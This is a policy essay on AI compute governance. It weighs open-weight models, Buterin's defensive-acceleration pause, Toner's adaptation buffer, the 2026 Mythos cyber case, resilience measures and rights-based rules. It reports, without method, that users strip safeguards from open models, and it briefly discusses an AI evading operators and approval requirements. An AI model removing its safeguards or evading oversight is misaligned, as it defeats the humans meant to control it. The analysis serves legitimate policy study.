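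A provider could also steer what its users believe. Stanley expects people to rely on language models to do research, write and analyze their own data. If only a few companies supply those models, they can decide which biases to correct and which to leave in, and a slight bias may be almost impossible to detect. They can also turn customers away. Stanley compares them to the few credit card companies, which, despite competing with one another, have cut off both sexually oriented businesses and journalists whom officials disliked.

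Anyone who depends on a tool that somebody else can withdraw, alter or slant relies on that person's goodwill. As AI becomes part of how people work and learn, they rely on that goodwill in more of their lives. To stop relying on it, they need a copy of the AI that stays the same until they decide to change it. This applies Pettit's argument about the kindly master to software.

Having a copy of a model protects a user much better against losing access to it than against its biases. *Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025) reports that users found the open-weight models of the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained one of them to remove the censorship, which no outsider could have done with a closed model. Stanley is unsure how thorough such repairs are. More training may stop a model from avoiding a subject, but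 if the developer removed that subject from the training data, the model may never have learned about it.

A speaker in Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* objects that a model is a black box even to people who have all its parameters, and that they would struggle to reproduce it even with the original materials. The nurse can refuse an update to her copy, but she cannot find out what is wrong with it by reading it. She depends on researchers for that, and they often need the parameters too. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the parameters.

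### What people gain from running their own models

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about actual users from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and adapt open models on their own hardware. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group the posts into 56 topics, and kept the 23 topics relevant to their questions. From these they took the threads with the most comments, excluding posts only about closed models, operating-system troubleshooting or particular consumer hardware. One researcher read and labelled the threads, and the rest of the team questioned the interpretations in regular meetings. The paper gives two different sizes for the final sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments.

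Members valued privacy and reliability. One used language models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on the premises. Another complained that a provider's unannounced updates had broken his workflow. Many wanted models that refused fewer requests, and one compared a heavily filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members also liked to experiment without paying for each use. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models work with, cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 from the cheapest provider.

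They also complained that installation was difficult and that open models were generally less capable than closed ones and worse in many languages. One member calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it paid for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. The savings seem to go mainly to people who already own suitable hardware or have very large jobs to run.

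Lee and colleagues conclude that open models are less a means of democratising AI than "tools for autonomy under constraint". Members could not train a large model and had to take what companies released, but they controlled where the model ran, who saw their data and when anything changed. That supports the arguments about privacy and independence, at least for these people. But they are enthusiasts, and the researchers chose their busiest conversations, so the study helps explain why some people like local models but is not evidence of how many others would. The complaints about quality are the findings most likely to have dated since January 2025.

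### Keeping up with the state

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears what AI will let governments do. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) quotes a Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even a cruel emperor could not watch everybody and had to rely on local officials who might disobey him, so his opponents always had somewhere to hide and regroup.

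Buterin thinks AI could make the limits on human attention matter less, as modern transport did with distance. He noted that OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, control a whole country. An army of robots would also have no one who could refuse an order, as soldiers and officials have sometimes done. Buterin credits people in such positions with preventing nuclear wars and saving lives during the Holocaust.

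On this view, rulers used to need the cooperation of many people, and that need restrained them. AI reduces that need, so something else has to restrain them. Journalists, courts and political opponents can help only if they have tools comparable to the state's, running on computers the state cannot switch off. Stanley gives the example of reporters and citizens using language models to search government or corporate records that are too large for anyone to read.

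The concern about hosted models being switched off is convincing. A newspaper that relies on one is most likely to lose access, or have its questions read, when it is investigating the government that can put pressure on the provider. The claim that the newspaper's tools could be comparable to the state's is less convincing, because the state has far more computing power and can download the same open-weight models. The newspaper may not need to match the state if exposing one abuse takes much less computing than watching millions of people. But it could only report an order to fire on a crowd, while a soldier could refuse to obey it.

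### Whether open models share out power

Someone who downloads a model does not get a share of the developer's profits or a vote on what the developer builds next. Lee and colleagues report that Seger and colleagues criticised most open releases for this. Widder and colleagues went further, arguing that even the most open release leaves research and development to people with a data centre's worth of computing power.

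Openness can also benefit the largest companies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in the *Wisconsin Law Review* that openness brings in startups and independent researchers, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench their own power. One way is to give away the model and make money from the other things people need to use it. Members of r/LocalLLaMA knew this and thought it a fair exchange as long as the companies kept contributing. One pointed out that Meta did not owe anybody its models.

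Members of the forum have shown that volunteers can do some of the work together. When one member adapted a model and could not afford to train larger versions, several others donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. But they were adapting an existing model, which takes far less computing power than building one. Another member doubted that anyone could still create a good model "in a garage or a small university lab".

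The supporters are right that people could keep using the copies they already have if Meta stopped releasing models. But the critics seem right about future models, because those copies would fall further behind every year and their owners would have to hope that another company released newer ones. Stanley concedes that small models owe much of their ability to the large ones from which developers derive them. He places some hope in researchers, many of whom want to publish their work and change jobs often, which spreads expertise even when their employers would rather keep it secret. These researchers would still need a large computer, and unless a public body or a group of smaller organisations offers one, they will have to ask one of the same few companies.

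### Many defenders

The argument from defence comes mostly from Buterin (2025). *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", describes a programme to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, without handing more power to a central authority.

Buterin thinks decentralisation and defence belong together, because free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest takes control, or they accept a protector who never gives up power. He therefore disagrees both with people who want to spread AI as widely as possible with little thought for defence and with those who want a central authority to defend everyone. Central authorities make mistakes, he argues, citing the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was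 airborne. Decentralised defence may also suit a distrustful public. Big Think cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, down from 73% in 1958.

He illustrates the programme with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect the new virus. Hospitals can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough for each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average. The outbreak is over in two months. Nobody has to wear Bostrom's freedom tag, and the defences would work equally well if someone had released the virus on purpose.

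Hardly any of this depends on powerful AI. The one local AI assistant that Buterin describes in detail helps its owner choose well-ventilated restaurants. His story is a good argument for distributing air filters and vaccine instructions widely, but it gives little reason to distribute chips. Software security would be a better example, since many people with capable models could look for flaws in the programs they use and repair them. But Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the operators of power and water systems may leave known flaws unrepaired for years.

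When there are many defenders, they also have to coordinate. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, expect billions of personal AI agents that know their owners' private data, and they want a decentralised system to avoid "a surveillance state". They admit that anonymous participants could corrupt such a system without being held accountable, and that others could benefit without contributing. They suggest that a network of better-resourced "super-nodes" could enforce the rules. They believe this would keep the system decentralised, but ordinary participants would again be subject to someone more powerful.

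Attacks that succeed quickly are the hardest cases for Buterin's argument. His 2023 essay cites smog and the hole in the ozone layer as grounds for optimism, because earlier technology caused both and later effort reduced them. People had decades to respond to those problems, but would have far less time after the release of a pathogen that killed billions.

### A release that nobody can undo

The risks of open-weight models are hard to manage because nobody can recall the copy that the nurse's neighbour has, watch how he uses it or stop him training away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. If testers found in it the fault they had found in GPT-4o, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not get the old copies back. Users can also easily switch off any filter that is separate from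 the model, and they have already made thousands of text models with the safeguards disabled.

Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This is a terrible harm, though not a threat to civilisation, and it shows that people remove safeguards from models and share the results.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA were mostly unworried about misuse. They argued that bad actors will always exist, whatever models are available, and that a ban would push people towards untrustworthy files on a black market. Some even saw a benefit in being unable to withdraw a published model, because that makes restrictive laws pointless. The black market is a reasonable concern. But Bostrom also assumes that there will always be bad actors, and he worries about how much harm one of them could do.

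In a more careful reply to the US government, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. Supporters of monitoring would repeat that undoing an unnecessary rule is easier than undoing the release of a model. Buterin gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks a totalitarian government with AI surveillance could stay in power forever, so losing one's freedom might be as irreversible as releasing a model.

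Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data for open models may be a technical compromise, and Casper and colleagues describe attempts to do this. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training took, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering of this sort has greatly reduced what models know about biological risks, though another team tried it with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. For hacking, the researchers do not yet know how well it can work, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Someone with enough data and patience can undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make that very laborious.

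Developers could also release models in stages, first offering access through their own servers and then publishing the parameters only if nothing alarming happened. The nurse might then get her home model some months later, with gaps in its knowledge of virology, but this would be a small loss for her purposes.

### What the supporters concede about catastrophe

The supporters differ in how much they concede about catastrophic misuse. The members of r/LocalLLaMA conceded very little. Stanley considers the question of who AI will empower more urgent than "speculative musings" about human-level AI, and he focuses mostly on the power of companies and governments. Buterin concedes far more. He wrote in 2023 that a superintelligent AI could leave no human survivors, and he cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average.

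That year Buterin also asked people online whether they would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to use freely. Respondents on all three platforms overwhelmingly chose the delay, whoever the monopolist was. The polls were informal and mostly reached his followers, but they suggest that many people who dislike concentrated power would accept a delay to avoid it.

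The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who told him that fifty years might be enough to build all his defences but powerful AI could be three years away. In his 2025 essay, he accepts that the world may have to slow dangerous AI down as well as speed up defence. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

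His design for this pause puts a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware and leaves consumer devices alone. To keep running, the hardware would need new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so nobody could use them to shut down one newspaper or one country, or to exempt their own army. He thinks covering armies matters because he considers them the most likely source of an AI disaster, and ordinary safety laws tend to exempt them.

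This brings Buterin close to the supporters of monitoring large computers. He would accept a control built into data-centre chips, and he mentions registering hardware and verifying its location as other ways to make a pause possible. His proposed control protects privacy better than a registry of customers because it reveals nothing about what anyone is computing. However, any one of the three bodies could halt the whole industry by refusing to sign.

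The pause would also leave home computers running, along with every model people had already downloaded. Buterin intends this, because he does not want kill switches in laptops. But he calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, and he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop about five years later, so the defences would have to be ready by then.

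## The case for regulating conduct and building resilience

If laptops keep catching up with supercomputers, controlling who holds the chips will work only until laptops are powerful enough. The third group would therefore regulate conduct and build resilience rather than govern chips. A law might forbid the nurse's hospital from buying or using information about what she had been reading, whatever computer it came from. The man next door might get dangerous advice from his model, but a DNA supplier would check his order, and the city would have masks and vaccines ready if that check failed.

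Writers on resilience mostly worry about terrorists and criminals, while writers on rights mostly worry about employers, sellers and the state. Both groups think a rule or a defence should work regardless of who owns the machine.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects their conclusion that governments must keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

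Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target moves with the best AI of the day, so a government that wants to know who is building the most advanced models can keep looking at the largest computers. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and the computing needed to reach any such level keeps falling. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. The situation would gradually approach Bostrom's scenario, in which nuclear weapons can be made from common materials such as glass.

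Many advocates of open models stop once they have argued that controls will fail. Toner criticises them for this because the argument does nothing to address the threat of smallpox. She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first signs of a dangerous capability and its wide spread.

The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability, perhaps because tests show models getting close to it. A leading developer then builds a model that has it, and for a while only that developer and its chosen customers can use it. Competitors catch up, costs fall, and the buffer ends when somebody releases an open-weight model with the same ability, which attackers can use without anyone's permission. Until then, defenders know roughly what is coming and could train the operators of power and water systems, build the best models into widely used security software,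 or stockpile protective equipment and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by forecasting better, so that it starts earlier. This is why Toner welcomes trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. They can also delay the buffer's end by keeping new models private for some months or years. So Toner does support a limited form of nonproliferation, as a way to gain time that defenders then have to use.

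### What defenders did with their head start in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. As the think tank IAPS explains in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), Anthropic limited access to a few large technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. This was close to what Toner had recommended a year earlier.

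Defenders could have started before April. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. The Forum represents AI companies, and writing software differs from attacking it, but the forecast suggests that the new model fitted a trend people could already see.

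Finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real and serious, and Anthropic told the software's maintainers about roughly 530. By 22 May the maintainers had fixed 75. Several asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they could not design repairs fast enough. Anthropic has not published the underlying data, and the count came only six weeks after the announcement, so the final result may be much better.

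The open models available to attackers were only months behind closed ones. In June a Chinese developer released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If open models also took four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, the buffer would end between August and November 2026.

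For some purposes it may have ended sooner. Aspen Digital describes how the researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings from Mythos using less advanced commercial models. He gave these models a better harness, the software that lets a model use tools, open files and remember its earlier work. Comparing models alone would not show this kind of improvement.

Meanwhile, defenders were getting slower. The US government keeps a list of security flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and the median time to fully resolve one had risen from 32 days to 43. Attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws in less than a day on average.

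These events support Toner's account of the problem but give less reason for optimism about her solution. Defenders had the buffer, yet repaired only a small part of what they had found. Aspen Digital partly blames Washington, which it says put restricting models ahead of helping the organisations that run critical infrastructure. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer reserve AI's offensive abilities for well-meaning users.

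Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July, AI agents broke into several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its investigators asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, apparently because the material looked like hacking. The investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers instead. Supporters of spreading computing power can cite this as a strong example of why a victim might need a model that nobody else controls.

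The buffer is more useful in software than in biology, though. As Just Security points out, a model that finds software flaws is almost as useful for patching them as for exploiting them. An AI that can design a pathogen may also help design a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it. Defenders in biology would therefore need a longer buffer, but they have no reason to expect one.

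Toner concedes that the time may be too short, that operators of critical infrastructure may prove too hard to reform, and that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking. She writes that she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil. She still thinks that using the buffers well would be better than trying to restrict access permanently.

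### Preventing an attack, blocking it or recovering from it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) helps sort the possible defences by dividing the path to a disaster into five stages: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Measures aimed at the first two stages change what AI can do or who can get it. Societal adaptation instead reduces the expected damage from a given capability once it has spread. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

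In their example, terrorists use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements between countries to track down and prosecute the attackers. Defence makes an attempted attack fail, because AI tools have already found and repaired the flaw it would have exploited. Remedy limits the damage if the grid goes down anyway, with engineers who have practised restarting it and backup power for hospitals.

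Remedies have an advantage for anyone worried about surveillance, because they tend to require less knowledge of individuals than avoidance does. A hospital generator works regardless of who attacked the grid or which model they used, and it collects no information about anyone. Avoidance tends to require more because a government has to find attackers to stop or punish them.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Project Glasswing was far better at assessing the risk than at carrying out the response. Bernardi and colleagues expected that difficulty, noting that societies took decades to act on smoking even after people widely understood its harm. They worry that some damage from AI might become permanent before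 societies could adapt.

### Watching germs and watching people

Many resilience measures are forms of monitoring. Toner wants more disease detection and screening of DNA orders. Bernardi and colleagues suggest watching for intruders in critical computer systems, logging what AI agents do, and making companies publish total figures on how people use their models. Supporters of resilience therefore have to show that this monitoring differs from the kind they oppose, rather than simply claim to prefer defence to monitoring.

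A laboratory that tests a city's sewage for a new virus learns that people in the city are ill without learning who they are. Officials might later test the same samples for illegal drugs. This would be function creep, the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. They still could not identify a drug user from a sample that mixes the waste of half a million people, though they could come much closer if they sampled a single building.

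DNA screening comes closer to surveillance because it can identify a person. If an order matches a known pathogen, the supplier needs to know who the customer is and why they want it. But the supplier already has a name and address for the delivery. Screening covers only people who buy synthetic DNA and records what they order, whereas the filter on a hosted chatbot has to examine what everyone asks. If the nurse's neighbour orders a pathogen, the supplier can stop him without anyone reading her conversations or his. He might still get the DNA by designing a sequence the software does not recognise or by finding a careless supplier.

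Bernardi and colleagues mention that social media companies could counter election manipulation by automated accounts by requiring "proof of humanity" from anyone opening an account. This would affect everyone who wanted to speak on those sites and, depending on the design, might also tie every account to a legal identity. That would frighten a nurse who hoped to write anonymously about her hospital far more than a register of chips would. We can therefore infer little about a measure's effect on privacy from the label "resilience". The effect depends on whether the measure has to identify people, how many it covers, and how much the resulting records reveal about them.

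### When government action becomes extraordinary

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a policy centred on resilience. They argue that AI will probably spread through society as other major technologies did, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think that keeping AI in few hands encourages intrusive design. One of their examples is giving a chatbot access to a user's web search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. A nurse asking an innocent question would then expose all her other searches.

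In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the liberty of people or companies who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an executive order or a declaration of emergency.

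The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs, and the justification must be stronger still if a less restrictive alternative would work. The American letter that cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 seems to have had all three. The government feared misuse that had not yet happened, the burden fell on customers who had done nothing wrong, and the Commerce Department acted alone. It lifted the restriction on 30 June 2026, less than three weeks after imposing it.

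Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would require more than their supporters admit. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the material it controlled was scarce. In AI, the controls would have to expand with each technical advance, to cover open-weight models, published research or even the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

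They also recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a danger. It restricted exports, proposed a backdoor for officials, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They give a contrary example, in which terrorism with dynamite helped bring about the expansion of surveillance by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

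The three signs are useful for questioning a policy, but they do not measure how much it intrudes on people. The DNA screening in Toner's example shows all three signs. It guards against an attack that has not happened, it burdens suppliers and customers who are not planning one, and it began with President Biden's executive order on AI. Yet it restricts freedom only slightly, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want better screening. By contrast, a law that made every citizen wear Bostrom's freedom tag could avoid the third sign if a legislature passed it in the ordinary way.

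Supporters of monitoring large computers will object most to waiting for the first sign, a demonstrated harm. Waiting makes sense for harms that come as many small incidents, such as online fraud, but the first demonstrated harm from an engineered pathogen could be a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out precaution, and they reply that an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and acquire practical skill, so governments can intervene at those steps without controlling AI. That is a good reply as long as those steps remain difficult.

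None of this deals well with an AI system that escapes human control. Toner says her argument does not cover that case, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual version, in which institutions leave more and more decisions to AI, and suggest requiring human approval for the most serious ones. That would help with careless reliance on AI, but a system that was evading its operators might also evade the approval requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe from misaligned AI the most speculative of the risks they discuss. But they admit that some of the resilience measures they favour, including releasing open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course.

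Toner sees a use for chip controls in addressing this danger. She says export restrictions cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed to build the most advanced models. Her position is therefore compatible with monitoring the largest computers, as long as nobody expects monitoring to stop terrorists indefinitely.

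### Rules that apply to every computer

Better patches and more vaccines don't help someone whose employer is watching her. The rights strand of the argument starts from people in that position. In the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), Brennan, Kak and Myers West argue that people use AI, but companies and governments also use it on them. Its chapter *A Roadmap for Action* describes the dispute over AI as "a fight about power, not progress". The institute, which researches and campaigns on the technology industry, wants the public to decide whether and where others may use AI on them.

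Suppose the nurse's hospital wants to know which employees might report its false bills. It buys records of their movements and browsing from a data broker, and a model ranks the staff by how likely they are to cause trouble. Running her own AI at home gives the nurse little protection, because the records came from her phone and the websites she visited. Monitoring large computers does not help her either, because ranking a few thousand employees takes far too little computing to attract an inspector's attention. A law could protect her by forbidding the broker to sell the records, the hospital to buy them, or anyone to use them for this purpose. It would apply whether the hospital owned its computers, rented them or used a hosted model.

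The AI Now Institute prefers flat prohibitions, which it calls bright-line rules, to audits and risk assessments. It argues that audits require a strong regulator and have often given the leading companies more influence. It suggests banning AI that supposedly detects emotions, the sale of surveillance data about workers to outsiders, and "social scoring", the ranking of people by their behaviour or predicted characteristics.

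AI Now's most concrete proposal, made with a coalition of other organisations in February 2025, is an outright ban on using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. A shop that knows enough about a customer can estimate the most she would pay, and an agency that offers nurses shifts through an app could estimate the least each would accept. Under the proposal, a company would have to prove that it qualified for any exception a state allowed. Legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois introduced bills that year to restrict setting prices and wages in this way.

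Such a ban would remove one reason to collect the data. Inspectors could enforce it by examining how a company calculates its prices, which is less intrusive than examining what its customers do. Inspectors might still need some customer records to prove a violation. Companies would also still have other reasons to collect the data, such as advertising. The ban could be hard to enforce, because prices vary for many legitimate reasons and a customer rarely sees what others pay.

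AI Now would also limit the reuse of data that a company collected for a different purpose. When a company has gathered data unlawfully, regulators could make it delete the data and any model it trained on them, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done in several cases. Ordering deletion works much better for a hosted model than for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The institute does not think that regulating conduct is enough. It opposes rules that apply only to the final use of AI and exempt developers, who are often the only ones with the information needed to show that a system is safe. It would also bar cloud companies from competing in the market for AI models and make the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses. It thinks the ownership of computing power still matters, partly because rich and well-connected companies can resist or rewrite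 the rules meant to restrain them.

### When the enforcer is the offender

Rules on conduct need someone to enforce them. According to AI Now, in January 2025 only two US agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were known to have staff able to investigate companies' use of AI, and both teams then shrank considerably. A flat prohibition may be easier to administer than an audit, but investigators still have to discover violations.

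The problem is worse if the government conducts the surveillance. AI Now's roadmap describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, led by Elon Musk, obtained data from across the federal government while it remained unclear what they were doing with it. When a government breaks its own privacy rules, its own officials, courts or legislature have to investigate, and the government may be able to obstruct all of them. Resilience has a milder version of this weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to work together, which the US federal government does badly, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one signature.

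In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, Amba Kak, one of the institute's directors, concludes that government policy will not succeed unless people build power from below. AI Now's examples include nurses at the American health company Kaiser Permanente, who stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how ill patients were and how many nurses they needed. The nurses also forced the company to set up a committee to oversee the software. The institute wants councils of affected people to have a say in whether an organisation uses a system at all. This comes close to the democratic test of non-domination, because the people subject to the power would share control of it.

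The nurses at Kaiser could fight the software because they saw its mistakes at work and had a union to organise them. People whom an intelligence agency secretly watches have neither advantage, and they may never learn that they are being watched. A law against reading a nurse's stored conversations with an AI protects her only if somebody finds out when an official breaks it. If the AI is running on her own desktop, no company has a copy of the conversation for the official to read.

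## How long dangerous capabilities stay on large computers

Supporters of monitoring large computers can promise to leave the nurse's desktop alone only while the most dangerous AI needs a data centre. The three positions therefore disagree partly about how long it takes, after a developer builds a model with some dangerous ability, for a small group to get the same ability on computers that nobody oversees.

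### Raising the threshold or lowering it

Toner's two kinds of target require opposite changes to a threshold. A government can follow the frontier by raising the threshold every year, because the best models use more and more computing power, but it has to lower the threshold every year to keep covering a fixed capability.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main laws that set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who use more than 10²⁶. While these thresholds stay fixed, more companies will cross them with unremarkable models, and dangerous abilities that once required more compute than the thresholds will become possible with less. Supporters of thresholds suggest adjusting them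 over time, but Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, points out that it is unclear what evidence or procedure would guide the changes.

Toner says a capability that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Buterin guessed the gap was about five years.

### How long a small group would wait

Suppose the first developer uses C₀ operations to train a model with a dangerous ability, and the computing needed to train an equally able model then falls by a factor of k every year. After t years it has fallen to C₀ divided by k to the power t. A group that can afford C₁ operations can train its own model once the two amounts are equal, which happens when

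t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln k

If the first developer used C₀ = 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold, and a consumer chip does about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then 1,000 of these chips would do about 2.6 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, or roughly 1/390 of C₀. Eight chips, which would fit in a basement, would do about 2.1 × 10²¹, or roughly 1/48,000 of C₀.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed (k) | Wait with 1,000 chips | Wait with eight chips |
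|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.4 years | 9.8 years |
| 6 times | 3.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 16 times | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

The larger group has 125 times as much computing power, but at k = 16 this shortens its wait by less than two years. Because the number of chips needed keeps falling by a constant factor, multiplying a group's chips by a given amount only shortens its wait by a fixed number of years.

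The answer also depends on how much computing it took to train the dangerous model. President Biden's executive order on AI, which was in effect until January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A thousand consumer chips could do that much in 12 days. If a specialised model trained with that much computing were dangerous, the larger group would not have to wait for costs to fall.

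The calculation assumes that the chips work together without losses, that the group has the necessary data and skill, and that it can use other people's improvements as soon as they make them. These assumptions make the wait look shorter than it would be. The calculation also assumes that the group's chips never improve, which makes the wait look longer. Rahman uses an Epoch AI estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37 a year. With this growth included, at k = 3 a group on a fixed budget would wait 4.2 years instead of 5.4, or 7.6 instead of 9.8.

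### How fast the computing needed falls

The lowest rate in the table is from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computing needed for pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold by Gundlach and colleagues, based on the falling prices of open models.

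The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, the analyst found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less training computing power than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the analyst expected about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

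The individual lines ranged from a twofold fall a year to an almost 30,000-fold fall. In the discussion under the full post, a critic argued that such scattered results made the method unreliable, and suspected that two models built with unusually large amounts of computing were responsible. The median stayed at 16 when the analyst left both out, so the critic withdrew that point, but other objections remain. Newer models may do well partly because developers prepare them for the tests, and many use more computing for each answer, so some of the computing has moved from training to inference.

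Researchers at Epoch AI are more cautious about the same method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Its estimate of progress is faster than most earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. When the researchers drew lines as MIRI later did, they got a median rate of about 10, with a range of 2 to 400. They considered this quite unreliable and put it in an appendix. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 and a warning that the guess might change from day to day. A rate of 6 is therefore a reasonable middle value for the table, and 16 is not extreme.

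However, a small group might benefit less from these improvements than a large company would. The Epoch AI author thinks that most of the gains come from better data, some of which stronger models write. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using 3% of the computing power needed to train it. But somebody has to build the larger model first, and its owner could refuse to let a small group use it for distillation.

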